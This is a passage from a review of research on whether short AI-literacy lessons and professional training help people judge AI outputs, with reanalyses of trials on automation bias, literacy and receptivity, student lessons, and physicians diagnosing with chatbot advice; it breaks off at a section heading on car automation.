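Familiarity made up two-fifths of the score, and depended on whether people had heard about AI from friends, the news or elsewhere. Experience made up another two-fifths, and covered programming and whether people had used certain applications and thought of them as AI. Someone could reach a middling score by hearing about AI often and using a few apps, without learning how any of them worked. Exposure is a poor measure of knowledge, since the more experienced engineering students at Louisville scored lower on a test of AI literacy than their less experienced classmates. The survey dates from 2022, when far fewer people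 had used a chatbot.

Another problem is that the preprint reports the curve only for advice from an AI, although Horowitz and Kahn had the data to check whether it also appears for advice from a human analyst. If a little knowledge of AI makes people trust AI too much, the curve should be absent, or at least flatter, when the same advice comes from a human. If it looked the same, people with middling scores might be more willing to take advice from anyone.

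### Whether reliance really falls

The estimates come from a regression that includes the background score, x, and its square:

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289x − 1.547x²

plus terms for age, education and other characteristics. This curve peaks where x = 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. But three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so most people were on the rising part of the curve. The 16% at the end applies to a score of 1.0, and nobody scored above 0.90. At 0.90 the formula gives about 19%, hardly different from the 20% at the bottom.

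The squared term was statistically significant, which means that a curve fitted the data better than a straight line. It does not prove that switching rises and then falls, because a relationship that rises and then flattens out is curved too. In this invented example, switching never falls, but the best-fitting curve of this kind does:

| Level of AI background | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
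| Actual rate of switching | 15% | 23% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Rate on the fitted curve | 16% | 22% | 25% | 26% | 24% |

A quadratic curve is symmetrical around its peak. To fit the steep rise at the low end, it has to bend sharply, which makes it fall at the high end.

A better test would fit two straight lines, one to people below some score and one to people above it. A peak would be supported if the first line clearly sloped up and the second clearly sloped down. In the invented example, the second line would be flat or nearly flat. The researchers would need to set the rule for choosing the dividing score in advance, because trying many scores would make it easier to find a fall by chance. The preprint reports no such test. With a dividing score of 0.42, the second line would be based on fewer than a quarter of the participants.

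Horowitz and Kahn also plotted the average rate of switching at each score, which does not force the data into a symmetrical shape. These averages peak near the mean score of 0.22, then decline and level out. They are better evidence of a fall than the squared term in the regression, though they do not adjust for age, education or country. They also peak at about half the score that the regression does. The difference matters because the first peak is at an average level of background knowledge, while the second is at a level most people have not reached.

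The study later appeared in *International Studies Quarterly* (Horowitz and Kahn 2024), with the claim still in its abstract. Horowitz and Kahn write that automation bias occurs at lower levels of knowledge "before leveling off" at the highest, which could describe a plateau as well as a peak.

### Following wrong advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, later distinguished switches to correct advice from switches to wrong advice. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where participants could find the answer by looking carefully, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%.

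Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably far overstates under-reliance. Only about half the trials can have included correct advice, so participants would have had to reject nine-tenths of it. The number of trials suggests that the count includes trials in which people had already answered correctly and kept their answer.

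The cadets had more background in AI, averaging 0.41 compared with 0.25. But in a regression that controlled for group, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice (coefficient 0.069, standard error 0.116). This is weak evidence against the peak theory, because the regression fitted only a straight line, and a rise followed by a fall can produce a slope near zero.

The cadets' average of 0.41 is almost exactly where the original regression put the peak, so they should have been especially ready to switch, but they switched little more than half as often as the comparison group. Horowitz and Kahn's plotted averages fit this result better, because they would place the cadets past the peak. The comparison is rough, because the later study gave knowledge a weight of one third instead of one fifth. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared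 with 52%, which gave them a good reason to keep their own answers.

### Less knowledge and more interest in AI

Marketing research suggests that willingness to use AI falls steadily as AI literacy rises, instead of peaking at partial understanding. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies, and in most of them people with lower AI literacy were more willing to use AI. Most people expect the opposite. All 36 insurance executives whom the researchers surveyed said they would aim AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

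Six of the studies tested people's knowledge with multiple-choice questions, such as which of four products does not use AI (a basic calculator). The remaining study compared 27 countries. The size of the link varied. Among 1,006 Americans, five more correct answers out of 25 were associated with a preference for AI over a human that was 0.5 points lower on a seven-point scale. In another study, of 1,000 people, five more correct answers out of 17 were associated with only about 0.2 points less interest in AI products.

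Tully and colleagues think that people who know little about AI find it magical. Someone who does not know how a program could write a funny story may feel awe when it does, and want to use it. People with lower AI literacy agreed more that AI "seems magical". They also thought AI was less capable and feared it more, so their keenness to use it did not come from expecting it to perform better.

People with low AI literacy may be more interested in AI because it seems magical to them, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the link itself. In the study of 1,006 Americans, perceptions of magic statistically accounted for between a tenth and a third of the link. The researchers also ran an experiment in which 1,032 people read about AI-written music, described as either enchanting or efficient. The link between low literacy and interest was slightly stronger with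 the enchanting description, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

The last of the seven studies is more persuasive. The researchers randomly assigned 1,006 people to judge one of two sets of tasks. People with lower AI literacy were again more willing to let AI do tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, but people with higher AI literacy were more willing to let it do tasks such as checking a news outlet's sources or analysing medical test results.

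### Which tools people had used

Only one of the seven studies covered people's past use of AI. Tully and colleagues asked 401 people how often in the past six months they had used five kinds of AI tool: image generators, productivity tools, website design services, health apps and writing assistants such as ChatGPT. They averaged the five answers and found that people with lower AI literacy used AI more.

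Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, re-analysed these data and confirmed the overall link, then separated writing assistants from the other four tools. With controls for age, income and other characteristics, people whose literacy was one standard deviation higher had 32% lower odds of having used each of the other tools, but only 6% lower odds of having used writing assistants. The 6% difference could easily be due to chance. With the original study's controls, however, people with lower literacy used writing assistants significantly more often. The link for writing assistants is therefore uncertain, and it was weaker than for the other tools in both analyses.

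This matters for lay oversight because chatbots produce much of the text that people without technical training have to check. The study gives little reason to think that people who know less about AI are much more likely to use a chatbot.

Careless answers might also explain part of the pattern. Someone who ticks boxes at random will do badly on the literacy test and will choose "never" only one time in five. For each of the less common tools, between 65% and 78% of participants said they had never used it, so random answers would make low scorers look like unusually heavy users. About two-thirds had used a writing assistant, so the distortion would be smaller for that tool. This is conjecture, and two things count against it. The researchers screened out people who failed an attention check at the start, and the link remained after they controlled for scores on a general-knowledge quiz,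 which careless people should also have done badly on.

### Whether a decline and a peak can both be true

The theory that reliance on AI declines steadily with knowledge and the theory that it peaks at an intermediate level cannot both be right for the same people, outcome and measure of knowledge. Below the peak, the first predicts that people who know slightly more will rely on AI less, and the second predicts that they will rely on it more.

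Both results could still be part of a larger pattern. Tully and colleagues tested only for straight lines, and a straight line fitted to a peaked relationship will slope down if most people are beyond the peak. Most of their participants may have been beyond it. In the study of past use, the median score was 13 out of 17, when guessing would give about 4, so the sample probably included few people who knew almost nothing. However, this explanation does not fit Horowitz and Kahn's regression, in which more than three-quarters of people fell below the peak.

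A better explanation is that Tully and colleagues tested knowledge, while Horowitz and Kahn mostly measured exposure. People who have heard more about AI might follow its advice more readily, and people who understand it better might find it less magical. Both could be true of the same person.

The studies also used different tasks. Horowitz and Kahn's task, identifying an aircraft from the shape of its wings, has more in common with analysing test results than with writing an opinion piece. For analytical tasks like these, Tully and colleagues found that interest in AI rose with literacy, which agrees with the rising part of Horowitz and Kahn's curve, where most of their participants were. The outcomes differed too. Tully and colleagues measured whether people wanted to use AI for tasks such as writing a poem, while Horowitz and Kahn measured whether people accepted an AI's answer over their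 own.

Tully and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could fit two separate slopes to them and look for a peak. Even a clear peak would not show how teaching people about AI affects them, because Tully and colleagues, like Horowitz and Kahn, compared people who already differed in what they knew. Horowitz and Kahn's theory implies that a complete beginner who learns a little about AI will follow its advice more, whereas Tully and colleagues' theory implies that the beginner will be less eager to use it, at least for tasks that seem to need human qualities. Tully and colleagues call for research on how teaching people about AI changes their willingness to use it.

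## Controlled trials of short lessons about AI

Controlled trials can show what a lesson does by comparing people who receive it with people who receive something else or nothing. Researchers have run only a few such trials of lessons about AI for people without technical training. Several of the lessons made people feel more knowledgeable, but the effects on how well people judged AI outputs were less consistent.

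### Feeling better informed

The shortest lesson is the text that Puppart and Aru gave to Estonian school students. The comparison group read only its opening, a general introduction to ChatGPT's strengths. The rest of the text explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, so that after "The dog is", for example, "furry" is likely and "bottle" is not. It also gave advice on writing prompts and showed screenshots of ChatGPT's mistakes, including one that described an Estonian statesman as an Olympic wrestler. It ended with tips, such as asking the same question several times and checking facts elsewhere. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the full text and 0.9 minutes on the introduction.

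Students then rated, from 1 to 4, how far they agreed that the text had left them better informed.

| Better informed about | Full text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| How ChatGPT works | 3.37 | 2.77 |
| How to use ChatGPT wisely | 3.42 | 2.77 |
| ChatGPT's limits and risks | 2.95 | 2.77 |

The difference on limits and risks could easily be due to chance, which is surprising because much of the text was about them. Puppart and Aru suggest that students may already have known about ChatGPT's limits. Alternatively, students may have felt that the explanation of next-word prediction was complete, but learned from the examples of mistakes how hard it is to know when ChatGPT will go wrong. That would fit Rozenblit and Keil's finding that people overrate their understanding of mechanisms in particular.

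A more elaborate lesson also made people feel more knowledgeable. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, randomly assigned 274 American adults to an interactive tutorial or an 11-minute video on the history of AI. In the tutorial, participants acted as a language model in training. They guessed the next word in a text, imitated sample answers to questions, and then chose the better of two acceptable responses. An on-screen error score rose when they chose badly. Afterwards, the tutorial group rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70 and the video group at 51.4. The difference was about 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for the two clear differences among the Estonian students.

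Neither trial reports a full test of what people had learned, so the higher ratings may have been justified. Someone who has just learned that chatbots predict words does know more than before.

People can also feel more capable after a lesson that explains very little about how AI works. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of three five-minute videos or no video. All three videos included the same short account of how language models learn from data. The "machine" video then explained how the models generate text, the "tool" video described what they are good for, and the "companion" video presented them as potential social partners with intentions.

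| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Machine video | Tool video | No video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in getting a language model to do what they want | 5.15 | 5.39 | 4.70 |

The tool video raised this kind of confidence at least as much as the explanation of the mechanism did. Trust in the models' outputs was higher after the tool video (4.77) than after the companion video (4.31), with the other two groups in between. The explanation of the mechanism therefore made people more confident in themselves without clearly changing how much they trusted the AI, an effect that measuring trust alone would have missed.

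Chen and colleagues also asked participants how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired, and how confident they were in these ratings. People who had watched a video were more confident than people who had not, averaging 4.95 out of 7 compared with 4.47. But the videos led them to different beliefs. Those who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to language models than everyone else, averaging 2.76 out of 7 compared with 2.40.

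This is probably the best evidence from the trials that a few minutes of information about AI can make people surer without making them more accurate. If conflicting messages make people more certain, some of them are presumably becoming more certain of something false. But the researchers pooled the three videos for this comparison, so the increase may have differed between them. People who watched a video also spent more than twice as long on the study, and the extra time may have helped them feel sure. The ratings covered only beliefs about what language models are, and someone could be too sure of those and still judge a chatbot's answers well.

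### Judging answers after an explanation

After reading, the Estonian students judged ChatGPT's recommendations on eight mathematical puzzles. Half of the recommendations were wrong. The full text did not clearly reduce over-reliance, and it increased under-reliance.

| | Full text (19 students) | Introduction only (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right recommendations rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |
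| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 3.58 | 3.67 |

Only the difference in rejecting right recommendations was statistically significant. We can combine the two error rates into d′, the index of discrimination, using the group averages:

- full text: z(0.632) − z(0.487) = 0.336 − (−0.033) = 0.37
- introduction only: z(0.809) − z(0.559) = 0.874 − 0.148 = 0.73

On these figures, students who read the full text were about half as good at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. This is only an illustration. If we treat every answer as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.96 to 0.25, so the text might have made no difference or even helped a little.

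If the lesson had only made students warier, d′ would have stayed at the comparison group's 0.73. Students who rejected 36.8% of right recommendations would then have accepted about 35% of the wrong ones, but they accepted 48.7%. Puppart and Aru also doubt that a general aversion to ChatGPT explains their results, because it should have reduced over-reliance too. With so few students, though, the gap between 35% and 48.7% could be due to chance.

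The text's content may explain why it did not help students find the errors. It warned that ChatGPT can fail at mathematics and logic, but also that its mistakes are unpredictable. Students therefore had reason to doubt every recommendation but could not tell which were wrong. They saw each recommendation as a screenshot, so they also could not follow the text's advice to ask again or request the reasoning.

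Students who rejected a recommendation rarely knew the right answer. They had to choose from four other answers, and after rejecting wrong advice they chose correctly in 22 of 69 cases (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The extra rejections were about 0.7 of a puzzle per student, and 31 of the 41 rejections came on two of the four puzzles with correct recommendations. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students for reading the full text in under 30 seconds. The remaining readers may have been more diligent than the comparison group, so the two groups no longer differed only by chance. Because the comparison group had read only about ChatGPT's strengths, they may also have accepted its advice more readily than students who had read nothing.

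The text hardly changed students' confidence in their answers, but they made fewer correct decisions about whether to accept a recommendation, 57% compared with 62.5%. Their overconfidence may therefore have increased because of worse judgement, which also caused much of the increase in Hong and colleagues' experiment on diagnosis.

The machine video had a more encouraging effect. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues recruited 604 new people. About three-quarters watched one of the same videos, and the rest watched none. Everyone answered eight of the hard factual questions that Kim and colleagues had used. For each question, they were shown an answer from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were right, and half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones came with explanations that contradicted themselves.

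The videos did not change how often people agreed with Theta overall, which was between 74% and 77% in every group. But people who saw the machine video were more sensitive to contradictions. They agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory answers and 87% of the consistent ones, compared with averages of 62% and 85% across all groups. Watching an explanation of how language models generate text may therefore have made people read more critically.

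Noticing contradictions could not improve participants' scores in this experiment, because right and wrong answers contained them equally often. Participants got about 45% of the questions right whether or not Theta contradicted itself. In Kim and colleagues' original experiment, only wrong answers came with self-contradictory explanations, so noticing contradictions would have reduced over-reliance there. Chen and colleagues had expected the videos to change overall reliance, but the videos had no such effect, so the result for contradictions needs to be repeated before anyone designs a lesson around it.

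Participants in the experiment were also more confident when they were less accurate. When Theta was right, they got 67% of the questions right and rated their confidence at 4.82 out of 7. When it was wrong, they got only 25% right but rated their confidence at 5.10. Chen and colleagues report these ratings by type of answer, not by video, so the experiment cannot show whether the machine video made people more or less overconfident.

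Fan and colleagues tested whether their tutorial made people harder to persuade. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that tried to get them to donate to Save the Children, give money for no stated cause, or book a particular hotel. The odds that the chatbot succeeded were 42% lower in the tutorial group, but the 95% confidence interval ranged from 1% to 66% lower.

The chatbot's success rate fell in all three situations, including the appeal for a real charity, which suggests that the tutorial made people warier in general. Some figures suggest that people also got better at telling the requests apart. Among those who agreed to pay, the tutorial group gave more to the charity ($72 compared with $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 compared with $61). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and the tutorial may have changed who refused. The tutorial also included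 examples of manipulation and had participants write persuasive messages, so people may have learned more from those parts than from the explanation of how models are trained.

Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points out of 7 in both groups, so a loss of trust does not explain why the tutorial group was harder to persuade. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) argues that AI literacy recalibrates people's trust instead of increasing it. The fall in trust is consistent with this, but a single rating of trust in AI cannot show whether people trust an AI less when it is wrong and no less when it is right, as recalibration would require.

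### Practice in questioning a chatbot

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* reports a trial of a longer lesson with more practice. Pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school attended a two-hour workshop on how language models generate text and why a fluent answer can be wrong or incomplete. The class discussed faults in sample answers. Small groups then received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it on a chatbot, checked the result and revised the prompt if necessary. The exercises did not cover the science problems that the researchers used to test the pupils.

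Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended the workshop and 40 who had not each worked on six science problems with a chatbot's help. Every problem came with a suggested prompt, but the pupils were not told that half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
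| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score on the problems (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The largest effect was on follow-up questions, which workshop pupils asked about twice as often. They also seemed better at judging whether the chatbot had answered correctly. All pupils were more likely to call an answer correct if the prompt had been complete, but this tendency was stronger among workshop pupils.

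The researchers treated this as more accurate judgement because they had checked that incomplete prompts generally produced worse answers. To protect the pupils' privacy, they did not collect the conversations, so they could not compare a pupil's verdict with the answer the pupil had seen. The analysis also covered only problems on which pupils accepted the suggested prompt. Workshop pupils had rejected more of the incomplete prompts, so the two groups were judging somewhat different sets of answers.

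Pupils who attended the workshop were not clearly better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones. Their average d′ for this was 0.53, compared with 0.28 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the workshop did more to help pupils act on their doubts. Pupils without the workshop scored about four points lower when they replaced a complete prompt than when they used it, presumably because their replacements left out something important. Workshop pupils showed no such drop.

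The main weakness is that the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable instead of assigning pupils at random. One class may have been better at science or had a better teacher, and the researchers had no earlier measure of the pupils' science ability. Also, 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. If they were weaker or less keen than their classmates, their absence would have made the workshop look more effective than it was.

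Pupils rated their confidence before using the chatbot on each problem, but the researchers used these ratings only to adjust other results, so the trial cannot show whether the workshop made pupils more or less overconfident. Workshop pupils also filled in a questionnaire on attitudes to AI before and after, which showed no clear change on any single measure. This is nearly the reverse of the Estonian result, where students felt better informed but did not judge better. But the two questionnaires covered different topics. The French one included topics such as trust and usefulness, but not how much pupils felt they had learned.

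Exposure to a chatbot's errors may also change when students choose to use it. *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (Sivenas, 2025) describes an eight-hour course for 109 Greek 16-year-olds that included tasks designed to make ChatGPT invent things. In interviews, many students said they now used ChatGPT only for subjects they knew well enough to check its answers. This rule is sensible if students judge their own knowledge well, but those who overrate their knowledge of a subject will use ChatGPT for it even though they can't reliably check the answers. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the lessons caused the change, and Sivenas did not observe whether students followed the rule.

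### Showing people their own mistakes

Lessons about AI usually show learners the AI's mistakes, but the lesson tested in *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) also showed learners their own. The 249 participants solved logical reasoning problems, first unaided and then with advice from an AI system that was right two-thirds of the time. After six problems, they estimated how many they had got right. About half then did four more problems with feedback that gave the correct answer and explained their mistakes. The rest did the same four problems without feedback. Everyone then solved six more problems and estimated their score again.

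He and colleagues looked at the 87 people who had misjudged their first score and then received feedback. These participants' estimates of their scores were off by an average of 1.67 problems before the feedback and 1.14 after it. The researchers concluded that the tutorial was highly effective at correcting people's views of their own performance.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. He et al. had selected people whose first estimates were wrong, so regression to the mean would have brought their second estimates closer to the truth even without a tutorial. The experiment also included people who had misjudged their first score but received no feedback. Comparing the two groups would have shown how much the feedback contributed, but the researchers tested only the change among those who received it.

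The same problem affects a more worrying result. People who had at first underestimated themselves did much worse after the tutorial:

| First estimate | Accuracy before the tutorial | Accuracy after the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 73% | 55% |
| Too high | 46% | 51% |

He and colleagues suggest that people who had underestimated themselves saw the AI make mistakes during the tutorial and came to believe they were better than it. If so, the tutorial caused the kind of overconfidence the claim predicts. But both groups moved towards the 57% average for all participants, as expected from regression to the mean.

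The researchers also found that people whose overestimates shrank the most improved the most in accuracy, with a correlation of −0.77. This is partly arithmetic, because a higher score automatically shrinks the overestimate.

Random assignment gives a fairer comparison. On the last six problems, people who had received feedback did not differ significantly from the rest in accuracy or in reliance on the AI, after the researchers corrected for running several tests. Trust in the AI hardly changed either.

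Showing people their own results can still work, as it did when Withall and colleagues told readers their scores on the test they were judging themselves on. He and colleagues' participants instead saw the answers to four problems and then judged themselves on different ones. A teacher could combine the two methods by having students judge a set of chatbot answers, say how sure they are of each verdict, and then see how many they got right.

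### Explaining the mechanism or practising checks

Both the Estonian text and the French workshop explained how language models generate text and why they go wrong. The French pupils also practised finding and correcting faults, while the Estonian students only read about how to do so. That might be why the workshop changed pupils' behaviour for the better, but it also lasted nearly 30 times as long as the reading. In addition, French pupils who doubted an answer could question the chatbot further, whereas Estonian students could only accept or reject the recommendation.

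Other lessons have taught people about specific weaknesses of AI. Chiang and Yin tested lessons about machine learning on members of the public in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022). According to He and colleagues, these lessons reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task and made no difference to the others. This makes sense if a warning about AI only prompts people to look harder. A pharmacist who looks harder at a dose may notice an error that someone who knows nothing about drugs would miss.

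In an earlier experiment, which He and colleagues also describe, Chiang and Yin warned people that a model might perform worse on data unlike the data it had learned from. People then relied less on the model's advice in those cases. Such a warning is more useful than a general one because people learn when to be careful. In signal detection terms, people told only that a system makes mistakes have reason to raise their threshold for accepting every answer, while people told that it makes mistakes on unfamiliar cases can raise it only for those. This improves discrimination if they can recognise unfamiliar cases.

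The Estonian text did contain one such warning, that ChatGPT is especially likely to invent things when asked for something very narrow and specific. This could help a student check a reference, but not judge the solution to a mathematical puzzle.

Specific advice has also helped people spot AI-generated images. In *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025) randomly assigned people to read specific tips, general tips or none, and found that the specific tips helped. Judging whether an AI's answer is right is a different task, because an invented reference can look exactly like a real one, whereas a badly drawn hand may reveal that an image is AI-generated.

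Puppart and Aru describe an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text about AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. This means participants got better at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice, which conflicts with the Estonian result. Puppart and Aru point out that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT. Their own sample was also small enough that the conflict could be due to chance.

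In misinformation research, "inoculation" means showing people weakened examples of a trick before they encounter the real thing. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes applying this idea to AI literacy and describes a course based on it. According to the paper, nobody has tested whether inoculation helps people calibrate their trust in AI, and its own pilot course had no comparison group.

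None of these trials randomly assigned people to learn either how a chatbot works or how to check its answers. A researcher could do so with four groups: one learns how a chatbot works, one practises finding its errors, one does both in the same total time, and one studies something unrelated. If the claim is right, people who learned only how a chatbot works should become more confident than those who studied something unrelated, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Practice might improve that ability, or it might lower people's confidence by showing them how many errors they miss.

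### How many trials found more overconfidence

None of the six experiments in this table shows that a lesson increased overconfidence in judging AI outputs. Most could not have shown it, because they did not compare people's confidence in their own answers with and without the lesson.

| Experiment | People | Confidence in own answers | Tested knowledge of AI | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
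| Puppart and Aru | 36 | Compared between groups; no clear difference | No | Can be worked out from error rates |
| *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* | 116 | Rated, but not compared between groups | No | Indirectly, through the quality of prompts |
| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | 470 | No, only confidence in beliefs about language models | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues, second experiment | 604 | Rated, but not reported by video | No | Right and wrong answers, but videos compared only on overall agreement and contradictions |
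| Fan and colleagues | 274 | No | Self-rated, plus a check that the tutorial had worked | No |
| He and colleagues | 249 | Estimated scores, compared before and after | No | Yes, when the person and the AI disagreed |

Only Puppart and Aru's trial compared confidence in individual answers between people who had received a lesson and people who had not. It found slightly lower confidence after the lesson, which is weak evidence against the claim because the trial had 36 students and used a five-point scale. He et al. found that misjudgements shrank, but regression to the mean may explain this.

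The parts of the claim have more support separately than together. The Estonian text, the tutorial and the machine video all made people feel more knowledgeable or more capable, but the Estonian students did not get better at judging ChatGPT's recommendations. They also did not become surer of their answers, even though they felt better informed about ChatGPT. A lesson may therefore make people feel they understand AI better without raising the confidence that matters most for lay oversight.

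A trial would have to be large to settle this. Withall and colleagues compared 452 readers, and their 95% confidence interval for the effect of a text on overconfidence was about 13 points wide. The width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people, so the same measure with 36 students would have given an interval about 46 points wide. Narrowing the interval to 6 points would take roughly 2,100 people, more than took part in all six experiments combined.

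## Studies of trained people who supervise AI

People who supervise AI at work may get far more training than the few minutes or hours those trials provided, and they often know the subject they are checking. If training helps people supervise AI reliably, it should help this group most. The best evidence comes from studies of physicians who diagnose cases with a chatbot's help and of drivers of partly automated cars.

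### Physicians given wrong advice

In Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to receive unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and the other half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

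Using the advice was optional, and physicians could also consult their usual reference sources. About 70% of each group looked at ChatGPT's recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research. Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which participants had received the errors.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
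| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The 14-point difference is an average over all six cases. If it came entirely from the three cases with faulty advice, physicians scored about 28 points lower in those cases. But some of the difference could have come from the three cases with sound advice, because a physician who noticed an error might have stopped trusting good advice.

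The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not remove the problem. Because every physician in the trial had taken the course, it does not show whether the training reduced the problem, increased it or made no difference. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points from the same errors, the training prevented almost half the loss, but if they would have lost only 5, the training increased it. To find out, researchers would need to give both kinds of advice to untrained physicians as well, and compare their loss with that of the trained physicians.

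Neither of the trial's outcomes was a rating of the physicians' confidence. The physicians over-relied on ChatGPT, but they may have been unsure of the diagnoses they got wrong. An unsure physician might order another test or ask a colleague.

The same errors might have done as much harm if they had come from a person, since a physician who reads a colleague's mistaken note may also settle on the wrong disease. To show that people defer to AI in particular, researchers would have to present the same errors to another group as a human specialist's opinion. The distinction matters little for patients, because the physician has missed the error either way, but it matters for training. If physicians are just as likely to accept a person's errors, a course about chatbots may do little to help.

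### What trained physicians gain

Advice from AI can also make trained physicians much better at diagnosis. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians in Pakistan completed a trial in which a random half could consult a language model as well as their usual sources. Those who had the model scored about 29 points higher and spent no more time on each case.

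The result looks very different from that of an earlier American trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). That trial recruited 50 physicians by medical specialty rather than for any training in AI. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports the trial's scores.

| Diagnostic reasoning score | Trained physicians in Pakistan (mean) | American physicians (median) |
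|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 42.6% | 74% |
| With AI | 71.4% | 76% |
| AI alone | about 83% | about 90% |

In both trials, the AI did better alone than with a physician. The physicians in Pakistan closed about 70% of the gap between their unaided score and the AI's, while the American physicians closed about an eighth of it. The training may have taught the physicians in Pakistan to use the model better, but they also started from a much lower score, which gave them more room to improve and more reason to take advice. The trials took place in different countries, so the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

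The physicians' willingness to take advice could explain both the gain in this trial and the loss in Qazi and colleagues' trial. The training might have made them more willing to accept the AI's advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad, which would help them when the AI is right and hurt them when it is wrong.

Flawed advice may still be better than none. Physicians who received errors in half their cases averaged 73.3%, compared with 42.6% for trained physicians working without AI in the other trial. The trials had different participants and possibly different cases, so this is only weak evidence. A hospital deciding whether to use a chatbot needs to compare it with having no chatbot, but Qazi and colleagues compared flawed advice with perfect advice.

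Medical students seem to notice that an AI has influenced them without knowing whether it helped. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. The students who improved and those who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same.

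A student who knows the chatbot changed their mind at least knows which decision to recheck, but the ratings did not show students which changes to undo. All the students had heard the lecture, so the study cannot show whether the lecture helped. The students also did not say how sure they were of their diagnoses.

### Knowing the subject

Medical experience may protect people from an AI's mistakes better than a course about AI does. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes a study by Xu and colleagues in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning in plain language. For laypeople, the explanations raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If those figures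 are in the same units, the explanations improve laypeople's overall accuracy only when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time (21 ÷ 34).

The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing reason for a wrong answer. Medical students, who had studied medicine but practiced little, deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did. Xu suggests that an expert can test an explanation against what they already know, while a less experienced person treats the explanation as part of the evidence.

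But experience does not always protect people this well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

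| Mammograms rated correctly | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Radiologists at all three levels of experience did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that tested them only with correct suggestions would not have learned who could catch the AI's mistakes.

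Even experts sometimes defer to AI, perhaps partly because they see its recommendation before forming their own opinion. In Xu and colleagues' study, people, including physicians, followed the AI more when they saw its recommendation first. A hospital could ask physicians to record a diagnosis before showing them the AI's. This would use the knowledge they already have without requiring them to learn anything about language models.

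### Two descriptions of the same car

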